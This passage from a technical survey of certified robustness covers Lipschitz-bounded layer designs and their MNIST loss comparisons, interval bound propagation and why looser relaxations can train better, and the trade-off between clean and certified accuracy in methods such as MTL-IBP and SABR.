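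ul Abdeen and colleagues instead change variables so that the matrix inequality is convex in the transformed weights and multipliers together. The equation that links the transformed weights to the original ones is still not convex, so training may stop short of the optimum, and the semidefinite steps are still slow for large networks. Their faster version splits the condition by layer. The optimal value for each layer is then the square of its largest singular value, so this version gives up LipSDP's advantage over the norm product.

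A simpler solution is to design layers that satisfy a LipSDP-type inequality for any weights. Consider the layer

$$g(h)=h-2WT^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

where $T$ is a positive diagonal matrix and $T-W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalue. Let the input change by $\delta$, the neurons' inputs by $u=W^\top\delta$ and their outputs by $\eta$. Then

$$\|\delta-2WT^{-1}\eta\|_2^2\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2^2-4\sum_j\frac{\eta_j(u_j-\eta_j)}{T_{jj}}\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

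The first step expands the square and uses $W^\top W\preceq T$. The second uses the fact about each neuron that LipSDP uses, with multipliers proportional to $1/T_{jj}$. The layer therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1 for any $W$ and $b$. A stack of such layers does too, and multiplying its output by $L$ gives a network with constant at most $L$, which can be trained by ordinary gradient methods without constraints.

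Convex potential layers (CPL) set $T=\|W\|^2I$. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) compute $T$ from the row sums of $|W^\top W|$ with trainable scaling factors, again using Gershgorin's bound. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of an ordinary weight matrix by similar sums. Sandwich layers parametrise all the weights that satisfy LipSDP.

In 2026 Kuang and colleagues compared these layers with the plain norm product. They added the product to the loss as a penalty and increased the penalty's weight whenever the product exceeded the limit. They also tried replacing the ReLU with the pair $(\cos x,\sin x)$, whose derivative always has length 1, so no neuron has flat regions that make the product loose. The table shows the training loss on MNIST.

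| Lipschitz limit | Sandwich | CPL | SLL | AOL | Norm product, ReLU | Norm product, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 35.9 | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ | $4.6\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-6}$ | $4.1\times10^{-7}$ |
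| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The norm product with cosine and sine had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits tested, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. Ordinary test accuracy varied little, from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and limits.

The differences in loss also matter little for certificates. A loss of $\ell$ corresponds to a margin of roughly $\ln(1/\ell)$ over the nearest competing class, and dividing this margin by $\sqrt2L$ gives an estimate of the certified radius. At a limit of $L=100$, the estimate is 0.131 for cosine and sine and 0.125 for Sandwich, although their losses differ by a factor of 2.5. At $L=10$, it is 0.53 for cosine and sine and 0.57 for CPL. The strict limits give much larger radii, and at those limits the specially designed layers still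 have a small advantage.

### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Researchers have long observed that a crude bound can compete with a sophisticated one in training when the allowed pixel changes form a box. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinary network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

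| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals, then CROWN for the last layer) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines around each ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave the best result. With a perfect optimiser, they could not beat hBox, because hBox certifies every input that intervals certify. The best weights for intervals would also certify at least 86.8% under hBox, but gradient training with hBox did not find weights that good.

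Jovanović and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the loss can jump. CROWN places either the line 0 or the line $s$ below an unstable ReLU, depending on whether the input range extends further below or above zero. Suppose $s$ ranges from $c-1$ to $c+1$, with $c$ near zero, and we want an upper bound on $s-\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, which is never positive. For $c\le0$, CROWN uses the line 0 and gives a bound of $c+1$. For $c>0$, it uses the line $s$ and gives 0. At $c=-0.1$ the bound is 0.9, and gradient descent lowers $c$, moving it away from the positive values where the bound would be 0. The interval bound is $c+1$ on both sides of zero, so it is looser but has no jump.

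The other explanation is sensitivity, meaning that in some relaxations the bound depends on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way, so the gradient predicts the bound poorly beyond a very small step. DeepZ has no jumps but is highly sensitive. Changing a relaxation to remove one problem often made another worse.

If the optimiser is the problem, a smoother loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations (2024)* supports this explanation by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights. In the example above, averaging spreads the jump over a range of $c$, so the gradient near the jump indicates which side is better.

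Interval training also works because it changes the network so that interval bounds become much tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect and finds that training with other relaxations does not produce it. For a stack of linear layers, interval bounds are exact only if all paths from an input to an output have the same sign. In $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)$, for example, the two paths from $x_2$ have opposite signs and cancel, but interval bounds do not account for this. Removing such cancellations severely restricts the weights, and Mao and colleagues think this is why certified networks are less accurate on unchanged images.

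### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Since interval bounds restrict the weights too much and attacks too little, the leading methods for boxes of pixel changes combine the two. MTL-IBP minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{interval}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}} ,$$

where $\alpha=0$ is adversarial training and $\alpha=1$ is interval training. SABR passes a smaller box through the network, centred on an input that an attack has found. Mao and colleagues found that the size of this box largely determines how tight the bounds become, which fits the idea that a smaller box restricts the weights less.

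Neither mixed loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify robustness. A separate verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, produces the certificates after training. Using a separate verifier improves clean accuracy because the network only has to be certifiable by a strong verifier, not by intervals alone.

Certified networks are still less accurate than adversarially trained ones. De Palma tries to narrow the gap by training a certified network to match the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained teacher. The training loss combines the mismatch under attack with an interval bound on the worst mismatch. This significantly improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness on image benchmarks, and the certified networks had much higher certified accuracy than their teachers.

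Robust training does not always reduce clean accuracy. In Bertsimas and colleagues' tests, it also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR, from about 46% to 54% for the best methods. The networks were small and fully connected, and a mild penalty on sensitivity probably reduces overfitting in such networks.

The trade-off also makes published rankings unreliable. If one method has higher certified accuracy and another has higher clean accuracy, a single result from each cannot show which is better. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They tuned every method automatically with the same budget, using a faster verifier during the search.

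Most methods had settings that beat their published results on both clean and certified accuracy. When all methods were tuned equally, the newer ones improved on the older ones by less than originally reported, especially at large radii. Kaulen and colleagues found SABR generally better where clean accuracy is high and MTL-IBP better where certified accuracy matters more.
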